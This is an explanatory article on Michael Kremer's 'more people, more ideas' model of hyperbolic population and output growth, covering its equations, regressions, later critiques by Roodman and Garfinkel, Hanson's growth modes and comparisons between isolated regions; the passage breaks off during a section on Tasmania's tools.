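# Kremer's "More People, More Ideas" Model and Hyperbolic Growth

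## How the model turns more people into faster growth

Kremer's model is an economic explanation of why the human population grew faster and faster over most of history. In the model, a larger population has more inventors, their inventions let the same land support more people, and those extra people invent still more. The economist Michael Kremer expressed this loop in a few equations in his 1993 paper *Population Growth and Technological Change* and compared them with estimates of world population that start a million years ago.

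Growth of this kind is hyperbolic. Money in a savings account at fixed interest grows exponentially, which means that the percentage added each year stays the same however large the balance gets. In hyperbolic growth the percentage itself rises with the balance. One formula covers both cases:

growth rate = s × (level)^B

Here s is a constant, ^ means "to the power", and B is the scale exponent. When B is 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on the level, so growth is exponential. When B is above 0, growth is hyperbolic, and the formula reaches infinity at a definite date. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation of this form to population in 1960, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Kremer's simple model has B = 1, so a population twice as large grows at twice the rate.

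Forecasters care about this as much as historians do. If growth once sped up for a reason that could return, for example with AI doing the inventing, then the fairly steady growth of recent generations may be a poor guide to the future.

### Two old ideas

By the early 1990s, economists had several models in which researchers deliberately produce new technology. These models typically implied that a larger population means faster technological change, which most economists found embarrassing. Kremer asked whether the implication might be true for humanity as a whole over very long periods.

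A larger population can speed up growth in these models because technology is nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use an idea at once without using it up. Farmers each need their own plough, but they can all use the same design. Before Kremer, Kenneth Arrow and Paul Romer pointed out that inventing something therefore costs the same however many people use it, and Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon argued that more people means more potential inventors.

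Kremer combined this with Thomas Malthus's much older idea that technology limits population. When a better crop makes people richer, more children are born or survive, the land gets crowded, and income per person falls back to where it started. Under this assumption, an invention has a lasting effect on population but not on income per person. According to the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, for most of history, insights about growing wheat or raising sheep ended up increasing the population.

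Ronald Lee had already combined the two ideas in 1988, in a model close to Kremer's. The models differ in why people invent. Lee followed Ester Boserup's view that crowding forces people to adopt new methods. Kremer objected that incomes and the pace of invention rose together over most of history, whereas Boserup's view implies that richer people should have tried less hard. In Kremer's model, each person has the same small chance of inventing something without being forced to, so a larger population produces more inventions. David Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that the models also differ mathematically. Growth in Lee's equations can accelerate forever without reaching infinity on any date, while Kremer's reworking restores such a date.

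### The simple model

Output Y depends on technology A, population p and land T:

Y = A × p^(1 − γ) × T^γ

The exponent γ (gamma) is the land share, the weight in production of inputs that nobody can increase. The amount of land doesn't change, so Kremer sets T to 1 and it disappears. Dividing by p gives income per person:

y = A / p^γ

Better technology raises income. More people lower it, because each extra pair of hands has less land to work with.

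Now for Malthus. At one particular level of income, ȳ, population neither grows nor shrinks, and in the simple model population jumps at once to whatever number produces that income:

p = (A / ȳ)^(1/γ)

Kremer regards one third as a generous estimate of the land share. At that value, the exponent 1/γ is 3, so technology twice as good eventually supports eight times as many people, and population grows three times as fast as technology.

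Last comes invention. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and each invention improves technology by a given percentage, then

growth rate of A = g × p

where g stands for research productivity per person. The p in this equation covers everyone whose ideas can eventually reach one another, however slowly, which usually means the whole world and only occasionally a region without outside contact. Since population grows 1/γ times as fast as technology,

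growth rate of p = (g / γ) × p

which is the general formula with B = 1 and s = g/γ.

To see where the infinity comes from, note that the population now rises by s × p² a year. The solution, from a starting population p₀, is

p(t) = 1 / (1/p₀ − s × t)

The denominator shrinks by the same amount every year and reaches zero at t = 1/(s × p₀). Each doubling of the population therefore takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a century, the next takes fifty years and the one after that twenty-five, so infinitely many doublings fit into two centuries.

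The calculations here are illustrations, not Kremer's own, but they use the estimate of s from his main regression, 0.524% a year per billion people. With that value, the population takes about 95 years to grow from 1 to 2 billion, 48 years from 2 to 4 billion, and 24 years from 4 to 8 billion. Starting from 0.9 billion in 1800, the formula gives the following results.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
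|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 8.7 | 5.3 |

It reaches infinity in 2012.

Most of the formula's error for 1960 comes from the years between 1850 and 1875, when China's population fell and the world's grew at 0.4% a year instead of the predicted 0.6%. Such a shortfall widens over time, because a smaller population also grows more slowly. Restarted from the actual population of 1875, the formula gives 3.2 billion for 1960, which is fairly close. The error for 1990 has another cause. With the 4.45 billion people of 1980, the formula predicts growth of 2.3% a year. Actual growth was 1.8%, in a decade without any comparable catastrophe, so some part of the feedback between population and growth had stopped working by then.

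### Letting ideas get easier or harder

The invention equation above is a special case, and a convenient one. Following a proposal by Charles Jones, Kremer replaces it with a more general idea production function, the equation for how fast research improves technology:

yearly change in A = g × p^λ × A^φ

Lambda (λ) measures how strongly research output rises with the number of people. It is above 1 if inventors in large populations specialise and learn from each other, and below 1 if they mostly duplicate each other's work. Phi (φ) measures how existing technology affects new invention. At φ = 1, the simple model's value, each invention raises technology by a constant percentage. At φ = 0, each invention adds a constant amount, which is a shrinking percentage as technology grows. If φ is below zero, past discoveries make further ones harder because the easiest ones have already been made.

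Dividing by A turns the left side into a growth rate and leaves A^(1 − φ) underneath on the right. The Malthusian assumption ties A to p^γ. After substitution, the growth rate of population is proportional to p raised to the power

B = λ − γ(1 − φ)

Most of the argument about the model concerns this equation. The last term lowers B by an amount that depends on the land share as well as on φ. With a small land share, a slight improvement in technology supports many more people, so ideas get only a little harder to find each time the number of people looking for them doubles. Even at φ = 0, with λ = 1 and a land share of one third, B is 2/3.

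A value of B near 1, which is roughly what Kremer found in the population data, doesn't determine λ and φ separately. At a land share of one third, it is equally consistent with λ = 0 and φ = 4, which would mean that technology growth depends on existing technology but not on population. Kremer rejects that combination because, with φ at 4, the doubling of technology since the Second World War would have made its growth rate eight times as high, which did not happen. To estimate both values, Kremer adds evidence from recent decades, when technology grew at 2% a year and population at 1% in the economies that do the inventing. If that is a steady state, λ must be twice 1 − φ. Together with B = 1 and a land share of one third, this gives φ = 2/5 and λ = 6/5.

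Some poor and populous countries invented little, perhaps because people need a certain income before they can do research. If so, a larger population could reduce invention by lowering income. Kremer grants that this could happen when population jumps for some outside reason, such as people wanting more children. Even then, at a land share of one third, total invention falls only if each person's chance of inventing rises faster than the cube of income. The problem disappears in the long run, because in a Malthusian world population grows in response to technology and income per person stays constant.

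### Do modern estimates remove the hyperbola?

A low enough φ would reduce B to zero. Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, warns that the model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth with more recent data for a key parameter, and that the result depends on the estimation method.

The best-known recent evidence suggests that φ is far below Kremer's 2/5. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with the progress it produced. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, the 2017 working-paper version estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years. The paper measures such declines with β (beta), which equals 1 − φ. When technology improves by 1%, research productivity falls by about β percent.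 Roodman cites the published β of 3.1 for 1930–2015, which means a φ of −2.1.

The effect on the hyperbola depends on the land share. Suppose λ = 1. At a land share of one third, doubling the population requires a 26% improvement in technology, and with β at 3.1 that improvement makes ideas just over twice as hard to find. This almost cancels the effect of having twice as many inventors, so B is −0.03 and growth is almost exponential. At a land share of one tenth, the same doubling requires only a 7% improvement, ideas become about 24% harder to find, and B is 0.69.

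The table applies the formula to several published values.

| Source of the values | λ | β | B, land share 1/3 | B, land share 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| Bloom and colleagues | 1 | 3.1 | −0.03 | 0.69 |
| Working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* | 1 | 3.4 | −0.13 | 0.66 |
| Roodman, research measured in goods | 1 | 4.0 | −0.33 | 0.60 |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) | 0.75 | 2.4 | −0.05 | 0.51 |

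The lower β in the last row barely helps the model, because λ is lower too and the two changes nearly cancel. This is because the data fix only the ratio λ/β. When technology grows steadily, its growth rate equals λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. The same ratio determines the sign of B, which is positive exactly when the land share is below λ/β. With the figures of Bloom and colleagues, the cut-off is a land share of about 0.32, just below one third.

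Nobody in this debate has measured land's share of production in the ancient world. Kremer infers a share of one third from sharecropping contracts, in which landlords usually took less than half the crop, using a model without capital. Kremer also illustrates a version with capital (tools, herds, buildings), in which land's share is 0.1, labour's is 0.6 and capital's is 0.3. People can accumulate capital as output grows, so production depends less on the fixed supply of land. The version with capital seems more realistic, and its growth is still hyperbolic by a comfortable margin. Roodman reaches the same conclusion with a larger model, in which resources that nobody can increase have a weight of 0.1. In that model, constant output is unstable unless β reaches 10.

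Kremer's β differs from later estimates mostly because they count different things as research. Kremer used population, which grew at 1% a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that research effort grew at 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2015, faster than population because a rising share of people went into research. The second measure is surely better for the twentieth century, and it means that Kremer's φ of 2/5 is too high for that period. But a β estimated from American laboratories may not apply to Bronze Age farmers. The working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* puts β at 0.2 for computer chips and 7.2 for one measure of corn yields, and in some cancer research, productivity rose for a decade before it fell. Since the estimates vary this much within one country and one century, a single β for ten thousand years is a guess. Garfinkel's warning therefore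 holds in a limited form. The model does not guarantee hyperbolic growth, and with modern data it can stop producing it, but only if the land share is also near the top of the plausible range.

In the discussion under Garfinkel's essay, Roodman added that the test should be whether B is above 0, not whether it equals 1. Any positive B still makes growth accelerate and reach infinity at a finite date. But a B of 0.69 would give a weaker hyperbola than the one Kremer reported.

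### Why the full model never reaches infinity

Population becomes infinite in the simple model because the model assumes that population adjusts instantly to technology, as if people could multiply at any speed. Kremer did not expect this to happen. In the full model, population growth depends on income. It is negative when people starve, zero at income ȳ, and rises with income up to a certain point, after which it falls.

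Suppose population is growing just fast enough to hold income steady. A century later there are more people, so technology improves faster, and population must grow faster too to keep income steady. But people have more surviving children only if they are somewhat richer, so income rises slowly even in the Malthusian era. Eventually technology improves so quickly that population can't keep up at any income. Income then rises faster and passes the level at which population growth peaks, after which births fall. Kremer cites several explanations for this demographic transition: higher wages make parents' time more expensive, especially women's, and education becomes more worthwhile.

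World population growth peaked at about 2.0% a year in the 1960s. With the illustrative coefficient of 0.524%, the formula implies that population would need to grow faster than that once it passed 3.8 billion, which it did in the early 1970s. In the full model, population has to pass that level before growth peaks, so the date is roughly right but several years too late to fit the model. The date is close partly because Kremer estimated the coefficient from the same population series.

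If population growth has a maximum rate, population is finite on every date, and so is technology as long as φ is no higher than 1. The very long-run outcome depends on φ and on how many children rich people have. If φ = 1 and population levels off, technology settles into constant exponential growth. If φ = 1 and population keeps growing, technology's growth rate rises without limit. If rich populations shrink permanently, the number of people falls towards zero whatever φ is.

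### Growth after the transition

Jones thought φ = 1 implausible. It makes the growth rate of technology proportional to the number of people, and after the Second World War the number of people rose a great deal while productivity growth stayed flat or slowed. With φ below 1 the implication changes. The growth rate of technology is g × p^λ / A^(1 − φ), and it can stay constant only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow at the same pace. With population growing at a rate n, this requires

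growth rate of A = λ × n / (1 − φ)

Long-run growth now depends on how fast the population grows rather than on its size. If the population is constant, technology still improves, but its growth rate falls towards zero. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because research produces the technology, but population growth, which is determined outside the research sector, sets the long-run pace.

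This is consistent with the hyperbola, even though the same φ can produce both. Before the transition, better technology produced more people, who produced better technology. Afterwards, n no longer rises with technology, which breaks the feedback loop.

Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, derive the same result in a model with capital and research spending. Saving more, or moving more people into research, permanently raises the level of output but only temporarily raises its growth rate. They also find that growth can become cyclical if φ is strongly negative. When the stock of knowledge rises above its long-run path, new ideas become so hard to find that they no longer make up for the old ones going obsolete. The stock then shrinks, discovery gets easier again, and the economy overshoots in the other direction. They chose the parameter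 values for these cycles to stress-test the theory and did not estimate them from data.

Roodman notes that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person grew at a remarkably steady pace, averaging 1.7% a year since 1820. If population growth drives income growth, as in Jones's result, income growth should have slowed too. Part of the explanation, according to *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, the list of abstracts on Jones's website, is that more education, better use of talent and resources, and a rising share of effort going into research have kept US growth well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years. None of these gains can continue forever. With β = 3.1 and λ = 1, if research effort grew only as fast as a population growing at 1% a year, technology would improve by about 0.3% a year, compared with roughly 1.5% in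 the recent past. Jones concludes that growth at the frontier could slow markedly. That might not happen if talented people kept out of research by poverty in China and India and by barriers against women can join it, or, further in the future, if AI helps or replaces researchers.

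## What the long-run series on population and output show

Von Foerster fitted the 1960 hyperbola with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, colleagues in an electrical engineering department in Illinois. They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The curve that fitted them best was

population = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

where "years left" counts down to late 2026. The curve has a scale exponent B of 1.01, practically the same as in Kremer's simple model, but it had no economics behind it. Its authors reasoned only that people can communicate, so a larger population can form a stronger coalition against nature instead of just competing for food.

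The doomsday date of 13 November 2026 was a serious estimate of the year, with the day added as a joke. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist interviewed by Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper gave its date a margin of five and a half years either way. Von Foerster also did not expect the population to become infinite. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls from their conversations that von Foerster wanted people to act on population growth before finite resources forced them to. Rocha was responding to Javier Birchenall's article in *Science*, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark* (2026), which reviewed the formula's early successes and its eventual failure.

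The formula did well for about thirty years. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter around 1993. For most of the time before that, world population was slightly higher than the formula predicted. In 1990 it was 5.3 billion, while the formula gives 5.0 billion. Umpleby lists a 1987 follow-up in *Science* titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. By then growth had already fallen below the rate the formula required, but the lead from earlier decades hid the shortfall for some years. Population grew at 2.0% a year in the 1960s, when the formula required only 1.6%, but at 1.8% in the 1980s, when it required 2.4%.

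The gap then widened. For 2023 the formula gives 47 billion people, but there were about 8 billion. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, under the formula, population should have been doubling every six months by the end of 2025. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) reports that actual growth had fallen below 1% a year by 2020. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) puts it at 0.83% for 2026, with 8.3 billion people in July. The United Nations (2024) expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

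### Kremer's regression

Kremer tested the relationship between population growth and population size directly, rather than fitting population to dates. He divided the time from one million BC to 1990 into 37 intervals and compared the growth rate in each interval with the population at its start. The simple model predicts a straight line through zero. If technology improved at a rate independent of population, the line would be flat and above zero.

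The population figures for dates before 10,000 BC come from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey. Those from 10,000 BC to 1900 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. They relied on archaeology and anthropology for dates before 200 BC and on historical sources, such as Roman and Chinese censuses, for later dates. The figures after 1900 are mostly from the United Nations.

In Kremer's main regression, the annual population growth rate rises by 0.524 percentage points for each additional billion people (standard error 0.026). The line passes almost exactly through the origin and accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Kremer repeated the regression with different weights, periods and population estimates.

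| Data | Intervals | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main series | 37 | 0.524 | 0.92 |
| Main series, long intervals weighted more | 37 | 0.504 | 0.62 |
| Main series, after 200 BC | 27 | 0.537 | 0.91 |
| Evenly spaced intervals after 200 BC | 11 | 1.11 | 0.85 |
| Deevey's estimates | 10 | 0.522 | 0.98 |
| Colin Clark's estimates | 18 | 0.497 | 0.82 |
| John Durand's estimates | 5 | 0.816 | 0.98 |

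The high slope for evenly spaced intervals is expected, because these intervals last about 200 years and growth in the model speeds up within each one. Average growth over an interval is therefore higher than one would predict from its starting population alone.

Kremer also estimated the exponent, B, from the data instead of fixing it at 1. The estimates ranged from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on the weights and on whether the sample included the years after 1970. Kremer warns that quite different exponents fit almost equally well, so the estimates should be taken with "a grain of salt".

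Random errors in the population figures should make the relationship between population and its growth rate look weaker than it was. If an estimate is too low, population appears to grow unusually fast from a low level, which is the opposite of what the model predicts. It would be worse if McEvedy and Jones had filled the gaps in their evidence with a theory like Kremer's. Kremer checked their discussion and found a different theory, in which population jumps after a major invention and then levels off.

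Tests of whether one line fits the whole period gave mixed results. The line looks stable when long intervals get more weight. Without that weighting, there are signs of a break in 1970, consistent with the demographic transition, and of a higher line before 200 BC. If the sample stops in 1960, a break also appears in 1800. Kremer finds the 1800 break plausible because the industrial revolution may have raised research productivity or opened up a group of related inventions.

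### Roodman's random process

Roodman objects to how this regression handles chance. Kremer attaches a separate random error to each interval, whether it lasts ten years or 700,000. But a plague that kills a third of the population also removes a third of the potential inventors, and in the model this slows growth for a long time afterwards. Roodman shows that the regression is therefore inconsistent with itself. If its equation holds for five-year steps, two such steps in a row do not give the same equation for ten years. Because the regression leaves out how shocks build up, it may make extreme outcomes look too unlikely.

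Roodman replaces it with a process in which shocks arrive continuously and affect all later growth. Informally,

growth rate = s × (level)^B + δ + random shock

where δ (delta) covers steady gains or losses unrelated to scale, such as equipment wearing out. From any starting level, the process gives a probability for every later level, and Roodman chooses the parameters that make the observed history most likely. A climate shock could have delayed the wheel by a thousand years, so the actual path is one of many that the same process could have produced.

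The level here is gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. For GWP since 10,000 BCE, the preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. This is about half of Kremer's value but eleven standard errors above zero. Each doubling of GWP raises its growth rate by 46%, so each doubling takes about two thirds as long as the one before. In projections from 2019, the median year in which GWP reaches infinity is 2047, and the chance that it never does is about 10^−69.

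That tiny probability assumes that the equation is correct and will stay correct. It leaves out the chance that the feedback weakens or stops, as happened to population in the 1960s. Output shows signs of having fallen behind too. A smooth curve with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 would have doubled in the 13 years before 2019, but output actually took 19 years to double. Most observations also fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. Roodman counts this as a good fit, but only a fifth of them would fall there if the model had the right amount of randomness. History, or at least the estimates of it, has been smoother than the model predicts.

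Roodman doesn't treat 2047 as a literal forecast, since infinite output is physically impossible. Output could stay finite but increase greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or growth could destroy something it depends on, such as natural resources, and the economy could collapse. Either way, Roodman concludes, the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. This claim is much weaker than a forecast of 2047, and it is a reasonable reading of a positive B, because a system that amplifies its own growth has no steady rate to settle at.

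Even with a better statistical method, Roodman's result is also not an independent check on Kremer's for the ancient world, because the underlying evidence is missing. Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BC, so economists estimate it by multiplying population by a guess at income per person. Both the Malthusian assumption and the usual guesses keep that income nearly constant, which makes ancient growth in GWP almost the same as ancient growth in population. Roodman's population estimates for that era come largely from the same few sources as Kremer's. The GWP series adds information only for recent centuries, when income per person rose.

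### How far back the acceleration goes

In a 2020 review focused on those earlier centuries, Garfinkel traced early figures in the standard population series to a single speculative paragraph, and argued that a regression on such numbers reveals little about how people lived. Archaeologists can also estimate past populations from the amount of datable material that survives from each period. In Garfinkel's reading, these series do not clearly accelerate before the industrial era. If so, the history fits a simpler description about as well, in which growth was slow for thousands of years until a one-off industrial transition made it fast.

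Kremer's answer to the complaint about bad data was that the early estimates may be wrong by a large factor, but growth was so slow that the error in the growth rate is tiny in absolute terms. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then to the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from the year 1 to 1600. The rise in the growth rate after 10,000 BC is so large that no plausible correction would remove it. However, it coincides with the arrival of farming, so it could also be a one-off transition.

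The second increase is much less certain. Kremer's main series has 170 million people in the year 1, while the midpoint of Durand's range is 300 million. If we start from 4 million people in 10,000 BC, as Kremer does, Durand's figure implies growth of 0.043% a year up to the year 1. From then until 1500, the population in Durand's estimates grows at 0.035% a year. By these estimates, population growth did not accelerate over the farming era up to 1500.

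The slopes in Kremer's table are similar even though the population series disagree widely about early dates, because the slopes depend mainly on modern data. Deevey estimates 86.5 million people in 4000 BC and McEvedy and Jones estimate 7 million, yet their series give almost identical slopes. The eight intervals that begin in 1900 or later supply about three quarters of the variation in population used to estimate the slope in the main regression. An unweighted regression on Kremer's published figures for only the 24 intervals that end by 1700 gives a slope of 0.18, with a standard error of 0.09 and an R² of 0.15. This slope is a third of the main estimate and barely distinguishable from zero.

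A recent refit found much the same pattern in newer data. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, needed one curve for the years from 10,000 BCE to about 1700 and a much steeper one for the years from 1700 to 2000. On both curves the growth rate is a constant plus a multiple of population, as in Kremer's regression:

| Period | Constant (% a year) | Added growth per billion people (points) |
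|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1700 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 1700 to 2000 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

On the first curve, population rose about 130-fold while its growth rate rose only two and a half times, which corresponds to an average B of roughly 0.2. The second curve is close to von Foerster's and would reach infinity in 2030. Yakovenko attributes the change to fossil fuels, citing a linear relation between population and atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1700. That relation doesn't establish the cause, because more people would burn more fuel whatever the reason for population growth.

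The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied to Garfinkel that a one-off transition needs more parameters than a hyperbola and fits the period after 1500 poorly. A hyperbola needs a starting level, s and B, while a one-off transition needs a starting level, an old growth rate, a new growth rate, a date for the change and, unless the change was sudden, a duration. In Kremer's series, population grew by 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century, 0.33% in the early eighteenth, 0.58% in the early nineteenth, 0.82% in the late nineteenth and 1.8% in the 1950s. Wars and collapsing dynasties interrupted this rise in the early seventeenth century, among other interruptions, but the figures don't look like a jump from one steady rate to another, and a transition that took more than four centuries is hard to distinguish from acceleration.

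Christiano's point is strong for the centuries it covers, but it doesn't show that the hyperbola extends back to the Bronze Age. Roodman's reply, that any B above 0 is enough, helps more with the earlier period. The pre-1700 slope and the first of Yakovenko's curves both imply a positive B. With Durand's estimates, B could be negative, so the evidence for a positive B before 1700 is weak, and there is hardly any for a B near 1.

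Even where acceleration is clear, the series can't show what caused it. Kremer reports that the calendar year alone predicts growth poorly, but that an exponential function of the year can replace population in the regression if it rises at the right speed. He doubts that any obvious economic variable rose that way. Still, something else that sped up over time could produce the same curve, and there is no second world history to compare with this one.

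### A sequence of growth modes

In the discussion of Garfinkel's review, Roodman conceded that growth may have been episodic, with bursts separated by calmer periods. The economist Robin Hanson built a model of this kind in 2000, and it is the main alternative to a single hyperbola. By Roodman's account, it represents GWP over the past two million years as a sum of exponentials. Each exponential, or growth mode, has its own starting size and doubling time, and the main ones correspond to toolmaking, farming and industry.

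A fast growth mode can go unnoticed for a long time if it starts small. Suppose the old economy doubles every 1,000 years, and a new one, at first a thousandth of its size, doubles every 100 years. After 500 years the new economy is only about 2% as large as the old one, and total growth has barely changed. After 1,100 years they are about the same size. By year 1,500 the new one accounts for more than 90% of output, and the whole economy grows almost as fast as the new one. Growth accelerates during the changeover and is steady before and after.

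Deevey's population estimates show such waves when both axes are logarithmic. Roodman draws a similar graph of GWP, with time measured in years before 2050, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as gentle bumps along a straight line. Hanson treats the bumps as the real structure of the history, while Roodman treats them as deviations from the line, and neither is obviously wrong. The sum of exponentials can follow the bumps more closely, but that is to be expected because each mode adds at least two parameters.

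Hanson's model also makes the steady growth of the past two centuries easier to explain, because the growth rate is constant within an exponential mode, whereas under hyperbolic growth it would have kept rising.

The model is hard to believe as literal history, though, because it implies that the industrial mode already existed among our ape-like ancestors and has grown at its own constant rate ever since. Something that doubles every 50 years grows by a factor of about 10^60 in 10,000 years, so at the start of farming, industry would have been far smaller than a single person's work. The exponentials are better understood as a description of the data, and they don't explain what starts a new mode.

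A sum of exponentials never reaches infinity, but Hanson's model still allows growth to speed up further. Each mode has been much faster than the one before it, and from this pattern Hanson projected another mode in which the world economy would double in a matter of days. Roodman points out that if such modes kept following each other, growth would approach a singularity after all. Hanson's projection depends on only two transitions between the three main modes, so it gives very little guidance on when another might come or how fast it would be. Under his model, two centuries of steady growth are also weak evidence against another jump, since a new mode would hardly affect total growth until it made up a substantial part of the economy.

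## What comparisons between societies show

Comparing regions that had no contact with each other might show what made growth accelerate, which the world series can't. If population was the cause, larger regions should have pulled ahead, but if some outside cause sped up invention everywhere over time, regions should have kept pace with each other whatever their size.

Testing the model by comparing societies requires societies that could not exchange ideas for thousands of years. Modern countries don't qualify because they share technology. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but is far richer. This doesn't count against the model, because Belgians use technology invented all over the world. Kremer thinks Belgium differs in having the education and institutions to use it.

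### Regions that the sea separated

Around 10,000 BC the ice caps melted, and rising seas flooded the land bridges between several inhabited regions of the world. These regions had almost no contact with each other until Columbus's voyage. Kremer assumes that they started with similar technology and the same number of people per square kilometre, so a region with more land would have had more inventors.

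| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | The most advanced, including ocean-going ships |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | Farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and spear-throwers |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | Hunting and gathering without those tools |
| Flinders Island | 0.001 | 0 | Inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after separation |

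The ranking by technology matches the ranking by land area. Four regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so if technology were unrelated to land area, the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 24. Adding Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania, as a fifth region lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

These odds rule out luck, but not other advantages of a large region, such as a wider range of climates or more wild species worth domesticating. With only four or five cases, there is no way to adjust for such differences. The ranking by density is less certain than the ranking by technology, because the range for Tasmania overlaps the estimate for Australia. Kremer replies that more than half of Australia is desert, so Tasmania probably had fewer people per square kilometre of usable land than Australia.

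Kremer adds Britain and Japan, whose isolation was less complete. The sea cut Britain off from the continent around 5500 BC, and Britain fell behind until immigrants brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC.

### Can the model reproduce the densities?

Kremer also tried to predict the size of the gaps. He gave every region the estimated world density of 10,000 BC, 0.031 people per square kilometre, and ran the simple model separately in each for 11,500 years. Dividing the simple model's formula for population after t years by land area gives

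density = 1 / (1/d₀ − s × t × T)

where d₀ is the starting density, T is the region's land area and s is the usual growth coefficient. Kremer chose s so that the Old World ended at its actual density. The last column of the table shows what happens if doubling the population raises research output by only 41% (λ = 0.5, with φ still at 1). Kremer did not try this variant, but it uses the same data.

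| Region | Estimated density | Kremer's prediction | With λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 0.36 | 0.056 | 0.22 |
| Australia | 0.026 | 0.034 | 0.059 |
| Tasmania | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 | 0.032 |

The simple model correctly predicts that density hardly changed in Australia and Tasmania. But its prediction for the Americas is too low by a factor of six, even compared with Kremer's population estimate, which is at the low end of the published range.

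The fit also requires s to be 3.35% a year per billion people, more than six times the 0.524% from the world population series. At 0.524%, the Old World's density would have reached only 0.036 by 1500, but at 3.35%, its population would have become infinite about 73 years later. The simple model therefore cannot fit both the regions and the modern data with a single value of s.

Kremer suggests several reasons for the mismatch. Some estimates put world population in 10,000 BC at 10 million instead of 4 million. If we use the higher figure and treat sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, since contact across the Sahara was very limited, the prediction for the Americas rises to about 0.2. If we use the higher figure but treat the whole world as one unit, the required coefficient falls to 0.85%. Land quality and dates of separation also differed, and ideas took time to spread within each region.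 Finally, the simple research equation may be wrong.

That last explanation deserves more weight than Kremer gives it. With λ at 0.5, the prediction for the Americas is much better. The prediction for Australia becomes twice the estimate, but the desert could account for that. This variant has a scale exponent B of 0.5, so the regional comparison agrees with the early population data, in which any positive relationship between population and growth looks much weaker than B = 1 would imply.

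### Farming, density and income

Jared Diamond explained the ranking differently. He argued that regions with more domesticable plants and animals took up farming earlier, and that this head start led to writing, cities and states. The Old World was the largest region and, by his account, also had the best species for domestication.

Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, used Diamond's idea to test the Malthusian half of the model, which Kremer had assumed. If Malthus was right, places with better technology should have had more people per square kilometre but not higher incomes. Their main measure of technology was the number of years since people in each modern country's territory took up farming. They adjusted for land quality, latitude, access to water and continent. The table shows the effect of a 1% longer farming history in the countries with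 income estimates.

| Year | Countries | Effect on density | Effect on income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | +1.01% | +0.11% |
| 1000 | 26 | +0.83% | +0.07% |
| 1500 | 31 | +1.34% | +0.16% |

All the effects on density are statistically significant, but none of the effects on income are. In a larger sample of 147 countries, starting to farm about 500 years earlier was associated with an extra 0.5 people per square kilometre in 1500, when the average density was 6.

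Some hidden factor might have caused both early farming and dense population. To address this, Ashraf and Galor used only the variation in farming dates predicted by the number of native domesticable species. In the 96 countries with data on these species, this raised the estimated effect on density in 1500 from 1.39% to 2.08%.

This is good evidence that better technology mainly increased population. The evidence that it left incomes unchanged is weaker, because the samples are small and the income figures are rough. For 1500, the margin of error includes an income effect of about 0.4%. Ashraf and Galor also worried that the economist Angus Maddison, who compiled the income figures, might have filled gaps by assuming Malthus was right, though Maddison denied it. When they gave more weight to countries with better income data, the estimated effects rose slightly, and the one for the year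 1000 became marginally significant.

The same results make Kremer's ranking harder to interpret. If native species explain much of the variation in density among countries, they could also explain why the Old World was ahead of the Americas and the Americas ahead of Australia, even if population had no effect on invention. They can't explain why Tasmania was behind mainland Australia, because nobody farmed in either place.

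### Tasmania's missing tools

People walked to Tasmania from the mainland about 34,000 years ago. The sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and when Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had the simplest technology of any society on record. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich counts only about 24 kinds of Tasmanian tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including nets, barbed spears and sewn bark canoes.

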